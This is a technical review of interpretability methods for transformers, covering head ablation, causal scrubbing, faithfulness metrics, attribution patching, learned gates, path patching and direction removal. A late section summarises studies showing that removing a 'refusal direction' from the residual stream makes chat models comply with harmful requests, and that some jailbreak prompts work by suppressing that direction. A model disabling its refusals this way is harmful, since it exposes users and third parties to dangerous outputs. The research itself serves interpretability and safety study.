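| Basis for choosing the heads | Average number of heads | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal only | 5.00 | 0.890 | 0.645 |
| Both equally | 5.75 | 0.836 | 0.868 |
| Recovery only | 6.25 | 0.725 | 0.895 |

Heads chosen by zeroing alone removed 89% of the shift but were much worse at reproducing it. Zeroing a head can reduce the shift by disrupting the model, even if the head carries little information about the number of Bs. Giving the removal and recovery scores equal weight selected heads that removed only slightly less of the shift and reproduced considerably more of it. Even a high recovery score doesn't show that the chosen heads could produce the shift alone, since the rest of the model was still running.

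The order of the letters mattered too. With all the Bs first, one head reached 0.91 on removal and 0.97 on recovery, while 12 heads reached only 0.66 and 0.76 with all the Cs first. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers removed at most 7% of the shift on average in any order.

In separate runs, Li and colleagues kept the heads fixed and tried eight combinations of replacements for the two tests, including zeros, means, resampled values and random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Depending on the order of the letters, the lowest removal score among the eight ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, and the lowest recovery score from 0.57 to 0.84. The heads therefore mattered under every replacement tried, although some scores fell below the thresholds they had set for a strong result (0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery).

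Another experiment tested whether heads chosen using letter strings also affect answers about ordinary sentences. The model read 16 reports, some direct and some negative, such as "the item is not closed", and answered yes or no to whether more of them supported one state than its opposite. Zeroing eight heads chosen only on letter strings lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 69.0%. Zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, and zeroing heads chosen on similar sentences lowered it by 15.2. The letter prompts also asked for a yes or no answer, so the eight heads may help produce that answer rather than weigh the reports.

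### Testing a whole explanation by resampling

An ordinary ablation can show that a head matters but usually not what information it carries. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test claims about both. The researcher first draws a diagram of simple steps that might explain the behaviour and matches each step to a part of the model. In their example, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the model computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B computes whether the second is, and part D computes whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C play no role.

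Such a hypothesis implies that some swaps should be harmless. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making as many of the permitted swaps as it can, and then measures how well the model still shows the behaviour. A sharp drop in performance means the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Good performance after the swaps is less conclusive, and Chan and colleagues caution that an incorrect hypothesis can also pass the test.

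For the determinant error, a researcher might claim that one head carries only whether the column number is odd or even. If so, replacing the head's output with its output from any other problem whose column number has the same parity should leave the sign wrong. Causal scrubbing can test explanations of errors because the proposed steps don't have to be correct. If they give the wrong answer on some inputs, the model should be wrong on the same inputs if the hypothesis is right.

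The full procedure treats every path from the input to the output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the procedure often requires too much compute to be practical for large models.

### Six details that change the score

A simpler way to test a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's performance remains. Researchers call this the circuit's faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score depends heavily on details that look minor. They identify six choices:

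- the size of the units, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to overwrite a unit's output everywhere, on one connection to a later unit or along one whole path
- the replacement value
- whether to intervene at every token position or only at those the circuit specifies
- whether to destroy the signal in an ordinary run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

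No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues mainly tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for the John and Mary task. The original study overwrote whole heads with their means at specific token positions, and reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference between the names. When Miller and colleagues overwrote connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, so the isolated circuit typically favored the right name by a larger margin than the full model did. Scores were lower with resampling than with means, and lower when they intervened at every position rather than at specific ones. Scores rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

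The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The original study had divided the averages, and averaging the percentages instead gave a substantially higher score. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent.

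Miller and colleagues also examined small transformers whose weights other researchers had compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. One of these models computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. It uses one connection only to get each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information, so the connection appears unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it. An earlier comparison had tested three search algorithms based on resampling against a correct answer defined by zero ablation, and none had fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the search and the correct answer, and had every algorithm ablate connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

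They conclude that the replacement partly defines the task. If a circuit for the John and Mary prompts should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, they recommend zero ablation. If it should explain only the choice between the names, they recommend mean ablation.

### Which replacement to use

If a matched prompt is available, its activation is usually the best replacement for a first search. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to zero or the mean in most situations because it gives researchers control over what changes and tends to keep the model closer to its ordinary states. They advise using prompts that differ narrowly when searching and prompts that vary in every relevant respect when confirming an explanation. Swapping activations in both directions between the prompts helps avoid missing components that are needed together (AND) or are each sufficient alone (OR).

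Matched prompts are harder to construct for long solutions, where changing one matrix entry alters many later numbers. A reasonable substitute is a mean or resampled activation from the same kind of step in correct solutions. The mean requires only one run per case. Resampling uses activations that the head really produced, but each draw can push the model towards the answer for its source input, so it is best to average the results over several draws. If a researcher resamples several heads together, taking all their activations from the same source input preserves the relationships between them.

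Zero ablation is useful when the suspected cause is constant, such as a head that favours minus signs on every input. But a large effect from zero ablation alone is weak evidence that the head causes the error, because later layers may depend on the head's constant output. If the effect disappears when the mean over correct solutions replaces the zero, the head was probably doing the same thing in correct and incorrect solutions.

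Optimal ablation is worth the extra computation to support a claim that the model depends on the information a head carries. If replacing the head's output with the best constant, fitted on separate cases, still changes the model's output substantially, the change is much less likely to come from a badly chosen replacement value.

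## Ablating attention heads

Since an attention block's output is a sum with one term per head, a researcher can ablate a head by changing its term and leaving the others alone. For head h at token position t,

z_h(t) = Σ_s A_h(t, s) v_h(s)

output of the block at t = Σ_h W_h z_h(t).

A_h(t, s) is the weight that the head gives at position t to position s. The value v_h(s) is a short vector that the head computes from the residual stream at s. W_h is the head's part of the output projection. In GPT-2 small, z_h(t) has 64 entries, and W_h turns it into a vector of 768 entries, the length of the residual stream. Some models also add a fixed bias vector, which belongs to no head. Replacing z_h(t) with a vector r changes the block's output by W_h(r − z_h(t)).

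### Where to put the hook

Software usually doesn't compute the terms of this sum separately. It joins the 12 vectors z_h end to end and multiplies the result by the whole output projection in one step. The input of that projection is therefore the last place where each head has a slice of its own. Researchers overwrite the slice with a hook, a function that the software calls in the middle of a run and that can read or change a value there. If each slice has d entries and heads are numbered from zero, the procedure is

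```
for each case:
    run the model and record F
    for each layer and each head h in it:
        attach a hook to the input of the layer's output projection
            (the hook overwrites entries h*d to h*d + d - 1
             with the replacement value, at the chosen positions)
        run the model on the same case and record F again
        effect[case, layer, h] = second F - first F
        remove the hook
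```

A head may contribute to an error many tokens before the error appears, for example by copying a column number to a position that a head in a later layer reads. Overwriting the first head's output only at the position of the error would miss this, so a first search usually covers every position.

A common mistake is to attach the hook to the output of the attention block, where the vector also has 768 entries and can also be cut into 12 slices of 64. By then the projection has mixed the heads. Take a block with two heads that each produce one number, 3 and 1, and a projection that computes two output entries, or channels:

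channel 1 = head 1 + 2 × head 2 = 5

channel 2 = head 1 − head 2 = 2

Head 1 contributes (3, 3) and head 2 contributes (2, −1). Suppose the wrong token's lead equals channel 2.

| Intervention | Channel 1 | Channel 2 (the lead) | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | |
| Zero head 1 before the projection | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Zero channel 1 after the projection | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero head 2 before the projection | 3 | 3 | +1 |
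| Zero channel 2 after the projection | 5 | 0 | −2 |

Head 1 causes the error, but with the misplaced hook its measured effect is zero. The same hook makes head 2 look like the cause, although head 2 counteracts the error. The run produces no warning, because the output changes in a plausible way.

### Huang's audit of GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing piece of ablation code and measured how much it mattered. The main task was copying. GPT-2 small read four random common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts and used half to select heads and the other half for evaluation. The effect of each of the 144 heads was the drop, in nats, in the log-probability of the right word when the head's output was set to zero.

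Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced hook had a correlation of 0.057 with those measured with the correct one. The five heads with the largest effects under each hook did not overlap. A researcher using the wrong hook would have studied five essentially arbitrary slices of the block's output.

Huang's code includes tests that catch the mistake before any experiment runs. They check that the hook zeroes only the requested slice of the projection's input and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

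Accuracy would have been a poor measure here, because the model was right on 99.5% of the copying prompts and 0% of the prompts in a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. The average log-probability of the right answer was −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 nats on addition.

With the correct hook, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on the first half of the prompts. Four were in the first two layers and one was in the last. On the held-out half, removing one of these heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

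Zeroing these heads clearly affects copying, but Huang could not establish that the effect is specific to copying. It also worsened arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, 0.139 less than it worsened copying. For random sets of heads, this difference averaged 0.011 nats but varied widely, and 7.8% of the sets had a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads (p = 0.078). In a single larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274, though zeroing the selected heads still worsened copying more than zeroing random heads did. Since the model can't do the arithmetic at all, the effect there probably reflects general damage to its predictions, and much of the effect on copying may be the same kind of damage.

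Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. The two hooks again disagreed almost completely, with a correlation of 0.001 and no shared heads in the top five. This time the selected heads affected copying more than arithmetic, by 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). The hook problem follows from the architecture, so it should recur in any transformer with an output projection. The findings about particular heads are less general because they come from two small, closely related models and one division of the prompts, and Huang used only zero as the replacement value. Using means instead could reduce the effects of the four early heads.

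### Blocking attention to chosen tokens

Ablating a head's output at a position removes everything the head contributes there. To find which earlier token the head got its information from, a researcher can instead block its attention to individual tokens. A head computes a query vector at position t and a key vector at every position s up to t. Its score for s is the dot product of the two vectors, divided by the square root of their dimension, and softmax converts the scores into weights. The researcher blocks attention to s by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero.

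The head then still writes to the residual stream, and its remaining weights increase so that they still add up to one. If it gave three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first changes the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The output loses the first token's value and contains more of the other two, and either change might affect the answer.

Blocking other tokens for comparison helps to separate the two. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) does this for heads that may link an item in a scenario to a cultural identity named in a later answer option. The experiment blocks attention to the item from the identity associated with it and, as a control, from an unassociated identity. If the heads carry the association, only the first block should weaken the model's preference.

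Blocking one head may have no effect if other heads carry the same information, so many studies block a connection in every head of several neighbouring layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in", it cut the last position off from either the subject (the Colosseum) or the words that state the relation. Critical information reached the last position from the relation in earlier layers and from the subject in later ones. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which examines how models choose between named and described options, applies the same method in windows of four layers. As controls, it blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers.

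A third intervention makes a head attend equally to all available positions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does this by setting the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys to zero. Every attention score is then zero, so the head writes the unweighted average of the values. If, in the determinant problem, ablating a head's output prevents the wrong minus sign but equalising its attention weights does not, the head's selection of tokens is probably not the cause. The head may promote minus signs regardless of which tokens it attends to.

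In many recent models, attention heads share keys and values, which complicates some of these interventions. Llama-3.3-70B has 64 heads per layer, in groups of eight that use the same keys and values. Each head still has its own queries, attention weights and slice of the projection's input, so a researcher can ablate its output or block its attention as before. But overwriting a key or value changes all eight heads in the group, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Code can also mistakenly split the projection's input into eight slices, one per key-value set, instead of 64, so that each slice covers eight heads.

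### The pruning studies of 2019

Researchers first removed heads in large numbers to find out how many a model needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed a head by multiplying its output by a mask variable set to 0 instead of the usual 1. In an English-to-French translation model, they removed the 96 heads of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the translation score significantly, and four of those raised it.

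Although most heads could be removed individually with little effect, Michel and colleagues could remove together only about 20% of all the heads in the translation model, and about 40% of those in the language model BERT, before performance dropped sharply.

In the same month, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reported a much higher figure, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model and losing only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score that was about 30 for the full model. They trained a gate for each head, a number that multiplies the head's output, and penalised every gate left open. The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

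However, Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed, and functions moved to the surviving heads. Some heads that had tracked neighbouring words started to track grammar as well. Their result shows that an encoder can learn to manage with ten heads, but the other 38 may still have contributed to the original model. Michel and colleagues left the remaining weights unchanged, so their lower figures are the better guide to how much the original model relied on its heads, which is what an ablation study is meant to measure.

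Even without retraining, whether a head can be pruned is weak evidence about what causes a particular error, because both studies measured average performance on a test set. A head that matters in one sentence out of a thousand barely affects the average, but it could cause every error of one kind. It may also be normal for a model to have spare heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model of attention, pruning can leave roughly one head for each hidden feature of the data without much loss. The number of prunable heads would then depend on how many more heads the model has than the data has features.

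### Screening thousands of heads

Ablating one head at a time is practical in a small model. Huang's whole analysis of GPT-2 small took a little over three minutes on a desktop-class processor. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads, so testing each on 200 cases takes about a million runs of a much larger model. Testing each head separately at every position of a 1,000-token solution would take about a billion runs.

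Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It treats the measure F as if it changed in a straight line when an activation changes. If a is the head's output in the original run and a′ is its replacement, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a.

The gradient ∂F/∂a lists how fast F changes with each entry of a. Suppose a is (2, 1), a′ is (0, 1.5) and the gradient is (0.8, −0.4). The estimated effect of replacing a with a′ is −2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −1.8. One backward pass, the computation also used in training, gives the gradients for every activation in the model. Scoring every head at every position therefore takes only that pass and a forward run on each of the two inputs. Nanda estimates that patching every head and position separately in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt would take about 30,000 times as much compute.

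When the replacement is zero, the formula becomes −a · ∂F/∂a. Michel and colleagues had used the absolute value of this quantity, with the model's loss as F, to decide which heads to prune first.

The estimate is good only if F is close to linear between a and a′. On the John and Mary prompts, Nanda found it accurate for heads' outputs, queries, keys and attention weights, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. One reason is the normalisation before each block, which responds almost linearly to a small change but not to one that replaces most of the vector.

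Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for important components that attribution patching misses and identified two causes of these misses. Overestimating an unimportant component does little harm, because a researcher who ablates the top candidates will discover the mistake, but a missed component won't be among those candidates.

The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and its score for the first is higher by 8, which gives that token a weight of 0.9997. A patch to the query changes the difference to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12. The slope at the starting point is only about 0.0003, so the linear estimate for this change of −10 is a fall of 0.003. The true fall is about 260 times as large. This can be fixed by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the linear approximation only from there on. Doing so for all queries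 and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a direct and an indirect effect. If a component's direct effect is 2.0 and its indirect effect is −1.8, its total effect is 0.2. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, at −1.98, the estimated total falls to 0.02. Kramár and colleagues address this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer cut off. When they cut off the layer responsible for the −1.8, the estimate becomes 2.0. They then average the absolute values of these estimates, so the component stays on the list.

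They call the method with both corrections AtP\* and tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared methods by the number of runs needed to find the most important components and confirm them by actual patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in groups, and AtP\* improved on it. The correction for attention accounted for most of the gain on heads. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so the correction for it helps less when averaging over many prompts. In that setting, they recommend only the attention correction for heads.

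They also provide a way to put an upper limit on the effect of any component the search missed. A researcher sets aside the top candidates, then patches random subsets of the remaining components. However, the tests compared rankings and did not establish how accurate the estimated effect sizes are. To claim that a head reduces the wrong token's lead by a given amount, a researcher still has to ablate it.

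Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute value of their effect. The sign is worth keeping when studying an error, because otherwise a head that strengthens the wrong token could rank next to one that opposes it.

### Learned gates

Both ablation one at a time and attribution patching measure a head's effect while all the others work normally. Causal Head Gating, which Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, fits a gate to every head simultaneously. Each gate G is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output just before the output projection. Unlike the gates of 2019, these are the only values that change, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The fitting procedure minimises

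loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G).

The first sum, over prompts x and their target texts y, rewards gates that make the target more probable. The second sum is over the heads. Its σ⁻¹ term, clipped to stay finite, increases with G, so a positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0.

A gate near 1 may mean that the head is useful or that its gate makes no difference. The second term is there to distinguish these cases. The researchers fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with each sign of λ. G⁺ is the result when the term favors keeping heads, and G⁻ is the result when it favors removing them.

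| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ | target becomes less probable |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ | target becomes more probable |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | little or no change |

In a study of errors, the interfering heads are the obvious candidates for the cause. If the prompts stop just before a wrong sign and the target is the correct sign, a head is interfering if suppressing it makes the correct sign more probable. The prompts should also include correct solutions, because otherwise the gates may learn to favour plus signs.

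Nam and colleagues fitted gates to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, grammar and common-sense questions. To validate the classes, they switched heads fully on and off in order of their scores. The target text became less probable without the facilitating heads, hardly changed without the irrelevant ones, and became more probable without the interfering ones. They kept the other gates at their G⁺ values, so the test confirms that the scores describe the gated model. A head's effect could differ in the ordinary model, where every gate is at 1.

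A second validation used heads that patching had already identified for six word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and for abstract patterns such as ABA. These heads had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. The researchers took each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, because a head could look irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in another.

Head scores vary considerably between fits. Across ten fits with different random seeds, 84% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation or interference at least once. In mathematics, between 14% and 47% of heads, depending on the model, counted as interfering in at least one fit, but no more than 1.3% did in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A single fit is therefore weak evidence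 that a head causes an error. Heads that interfere in every fit are much better candidates for ordinary ablation on held-out cases.

The method has a contrastive version, which fits gates that preserve one ability and destroy another. In one test, the gates were fitted to preserve the ability to infer a task from examples and destroy the ability to follow a written instruction. On forming plurals, a task not used in the fitting, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with an instruction fell from 98% to 0%. When the aims were reversed, accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with an instruction also fell, to 21%. The two abilities seem to rely on partly separate heads.

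### Path patching

None of these screens shows how a head's output reaches the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out, and used it to identify the name movers and other heads behind the John and Mary task. It changes what one part of the model receives from a head while everything else receives the original output. The part may be the final residual stream or, for instance, the query of a later head. The steps are as follows:

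1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual one, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the tested head's output from the counterfactual run, holding all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Save the value that the receiving part would have in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiving part with the saved value, and let everything after it respond normally.

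If the receiving part is the final residual stream, the change in the logits is the head's direct effect. But Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute in the second step, so the direct effect they measure includes routes through MLP layers and excludes only routes through other heads.

They worked backwards from the answer, first patching each head's path to the logits using a counterfactual prompt with three unrelated names. This identified the three name movers and the two heads that lower the right name's logit. They then patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four earlier heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

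Wang and colleagues also caused an error by replacing those four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the two names had exchanged roles. The right name led by 3.55 logits in ordinary runs, but the wrong name led by 3.16 after the replacement. Reversing only the information about the repeated name's position still gave the wrong name a lead of 0.99, while reversing only the information about its identity left the right name 1.77 ahead. The name movers therefore depended more on position than on identity. The same approach could show whether an error starts in a head that writes the wrong sign or in an earlier head that sends it a wrong signal.

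Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A researcher names the paths that supposedly matter, feeds a counterfactual input through all the others, and measures how much the output changes. Then

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the named paths intact) / (average change with none intact).

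Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how models continue repeated text. When "Nathan" has appeared earlier and the model now reads "N", it predicts "athan". According to this account, a head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, and a later "induction head" looks for a token marked with "N" and copies it. The researchers used a two-layer model without MLP layers, in which they had clear candidates for both kinds of head. On their scale for this experiment, zero was the result of treating every path through the induction heads as unimportant.

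The simplest version of the account explained only 28.2% of the behaviour. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens raised the figure to 48.6%. Part of the remaining gap came from how the induction heads find the token to copy. The results suggested that these heads also use words from before the matching token, so they match stretches of text longer than a single pair.

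## Removing a direction from the residual stream

Many layers can each contribute a little to one direction, so removing it may reveal a cause that ablating single heads would miss. The researcher first has to estimate a direction from activations, because a model's architecture specifies where its heads are but not which directions matter.

### Finding a candidate direction

The most common estimate is a difference of means. The researcher records the residual stream h at one layer and one token position, such as the error site, and compares the averages of two groups of cases:

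d = (mean of h over wrong cases) − (mean of h over correct cases)

v = d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, so v has length one. A drawback of v is that it reflects every average difference between the groups. If the wrong determinant solutions tend to involve larger matrix entries, v will partly encode entry size. If most wrong cases have a minus sign where the correct cases have a plus, v may encode little more than the token the model is about to write.

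Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of groups matters. They studied three reasons for a model to withhold an answer: the question is ambiguous, asks about something the model cannot know, or is harmful. Earlier work on harmful requests took its two groups from separate datasets, which also differ in wording and topic. Itai and colleagues instead built pairs from a shared template, such as a question about when "the 2006 film Casino Royale" came out and the same question without the year. They computed each direction from 64 pairs, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For all three reasons, directions from matched pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from separate datasets did.

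Matching does not remove every confound. Deleting a year from a question leaves the rest intact, but turning a harmful request into a harmless one changes what the request is about. To study errors, a researcher can sample several of the model's solutions to the same problem and compare the incorrect ones with the correct ones. The problem is then identical in both groups, but the model's text before the error site may differ, and v can reflect that difference.

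Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that computes w·h + b and predicts "wrong" when the result is positive. The weight vector w, scaled to length one, is the candidate direction. A probe can succeed by detecting something about the prompt that has little to do with how the model chooses its response. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether it would answer a request or ask a clarifying question. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. But a probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the responses, reached 0.72. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and both models represent that.

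A probe's direction can also miss part of the difference between the groups. Suppose the wrong cases average (2, 1) and the correct cases (0, 0), but the second entry is so noisy that the probe uses only the first. Removing the probe's direction, (1, 0), leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, 0), so a new probe could still partly separate the groups. Removing the difference of means, (2, 1) scaled to length one, makes the averages equal. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can do better than giving the same prediction every time. A nonlinear classifier or the model's later layers might still tell the groups apart.

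### Removal formulas and fixed doses

Plain removal subtracts the full amount of v, which is h·v:

h⊥ = h − (h·v)v

Two variants add a correction. One restores the average amount of v, using a mean vector μ, and the other stretches the result back to the original length of h. Researchers also often subtract a fixed dose of v, which is not a removal at all. Take h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and μ = (2, 4), and compare a second input where h = (1, 4):

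| Operation | Formula | h = (3, 4) | h = (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | h⊥ | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Removal with the mean restored | h⊥ + (μ·v)v | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Removal with the length restored | h⊥ × ‖h‖ / ‖h⊥‖ | (0, 5) | (0, 4.12) |
| Fixed dose of 3 | h − 3v | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) |

Plain removal is zero ablation applied to a single direction, and it has the same weakness. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) took a language model built on RWKV, a recurrent architecture, and removed a direction linked to refusing harmful requests. The model then wrote strings of numbers and word fragments. When they added back the direction's average amount from harmless prompts, the model wrote fluent text and complied with the harmful request. For an error, the equivalent is to add back the average over cases the model gets right.

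In a model with RMSNorm, changing (0, 4) to (0, 5) to restore the length has no effect on what the next block computes, because the block divides out the length of its input. It does reduce the influence of anything the later blocks add, because the vector they add to is longer.

Subtracting a fixed amount of v takes the same amount from every input, however much of v is present. In the table, subtracting 3 happens to remove all of v from the first input but takes the second to −2. If positive values favour a minus sign, the second input's new value favours a plus sign. Subtracting a fixed amount can therefore suppress an error by favouring the opposite answer, even where v did not cause the error. Only removing exactly the amount present tests whether the model depends on it.

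### Amnesic probing

Before chat models existed, researchers were already removing directions to test what a model uses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether BERT relies on grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, when it predicts words. They trained a probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

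One study found that a property can be easy to read from a model's activations without being useful to the model. Probes identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut it from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

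However, the repeated removals took out 264 directions for coarse parts of speech and 738 for the grammatical relations between words, from vectors with only 768 entries. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three properties with two methods that remove far fewer directions. One method computes a difference of means for each label. The other, LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues, equalises the labels' average vectors while changing the vectors as little as possible.

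For grammatical relations, word prediction accuracy started at 94.1% and fell as follows:

| Method | Accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Differences of means | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The repeated probes had by far the largest effect, but removing random directions reduced accuracy even more, so the drop is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The same thing happened with fine-grained parts of speech. With only 41 directions removed, the drop was much smaller but clearly exceeded the drop from random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels after each removal and retrained its output layer to use them. Accuracy recovered more fully after the two precise methods, which suggests that they removed little information besides the labels.

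### Is one direction enough?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reduced the method to one direction. They studied how 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests. For each model, they computed differences between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests and selected one. They excluded the late layers, where a direction may only reflect the words the model is about to write. Removing the chosen direction at every layer and token position made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones.

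The removal had few side effects on standard benchmarks except TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for a direction with three properties: removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves responses to harmless requests unchanged. For Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, removing the difference of means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Part of the original drop therefore came from content in the difference of means that was unrelated to refusal.

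They then searched for sets of directions and found cones. The cone built from two perpendicular directions b₁ and b₂ consists of every mixture λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ in which neither coefficient is negative, and every direction in it controls refusal. So a successful removal does not show that the model uses only that direction, because removing a quite different one might also have worked.

Even when two directions are at right angles, removing one at an early layer can change how much later layers write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues also required that removing either direction leave the other's activity unchanged, and still found several directions that control refusal. Some of these may correspond to different steps in refusing a request. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for recognising harm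 from one for refusing. Some prompts that trick a model into complying suppress the refusal direction but leave the harm direction intact.

The range of prompts used to estimate a direction also limits what removing it can do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request a model might decline, including harmful, incomplete and impossible ones. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Adding enough of any one direction made the model refuse nearly all requests, including harmless ones, though the wording of the refusals differed between directions.

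Removal brought out much larger differences. Joad and colleagues measured how many of a model's refusals each removal reversed on a shared set of harmful prompts:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of request (range over 11) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87% | 70% | 81% |

Removing one direction was enough to reverse most refusals, as long as the prompts used to estimate it covered every kind of refusal. Similarly, if removing a direction estimated from sign errors in 4×4 determinants doesn't prevent sign errors in other algebra, the cause may be the narrow set of examples rather than a separate mechanism.

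### One layer or every layer

Removing v at one layer does not keep it out of the residual stream. If v is (1, 0) and a later block adds (2, 1), the stream again has a component along v, this time of size 2. The block can do this because other parts of the stream may still hold the information needed to compute the same property. Elazar and colleagues observed this in BERT. When they removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. When they removed it from a layer in the second part of the network, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points.

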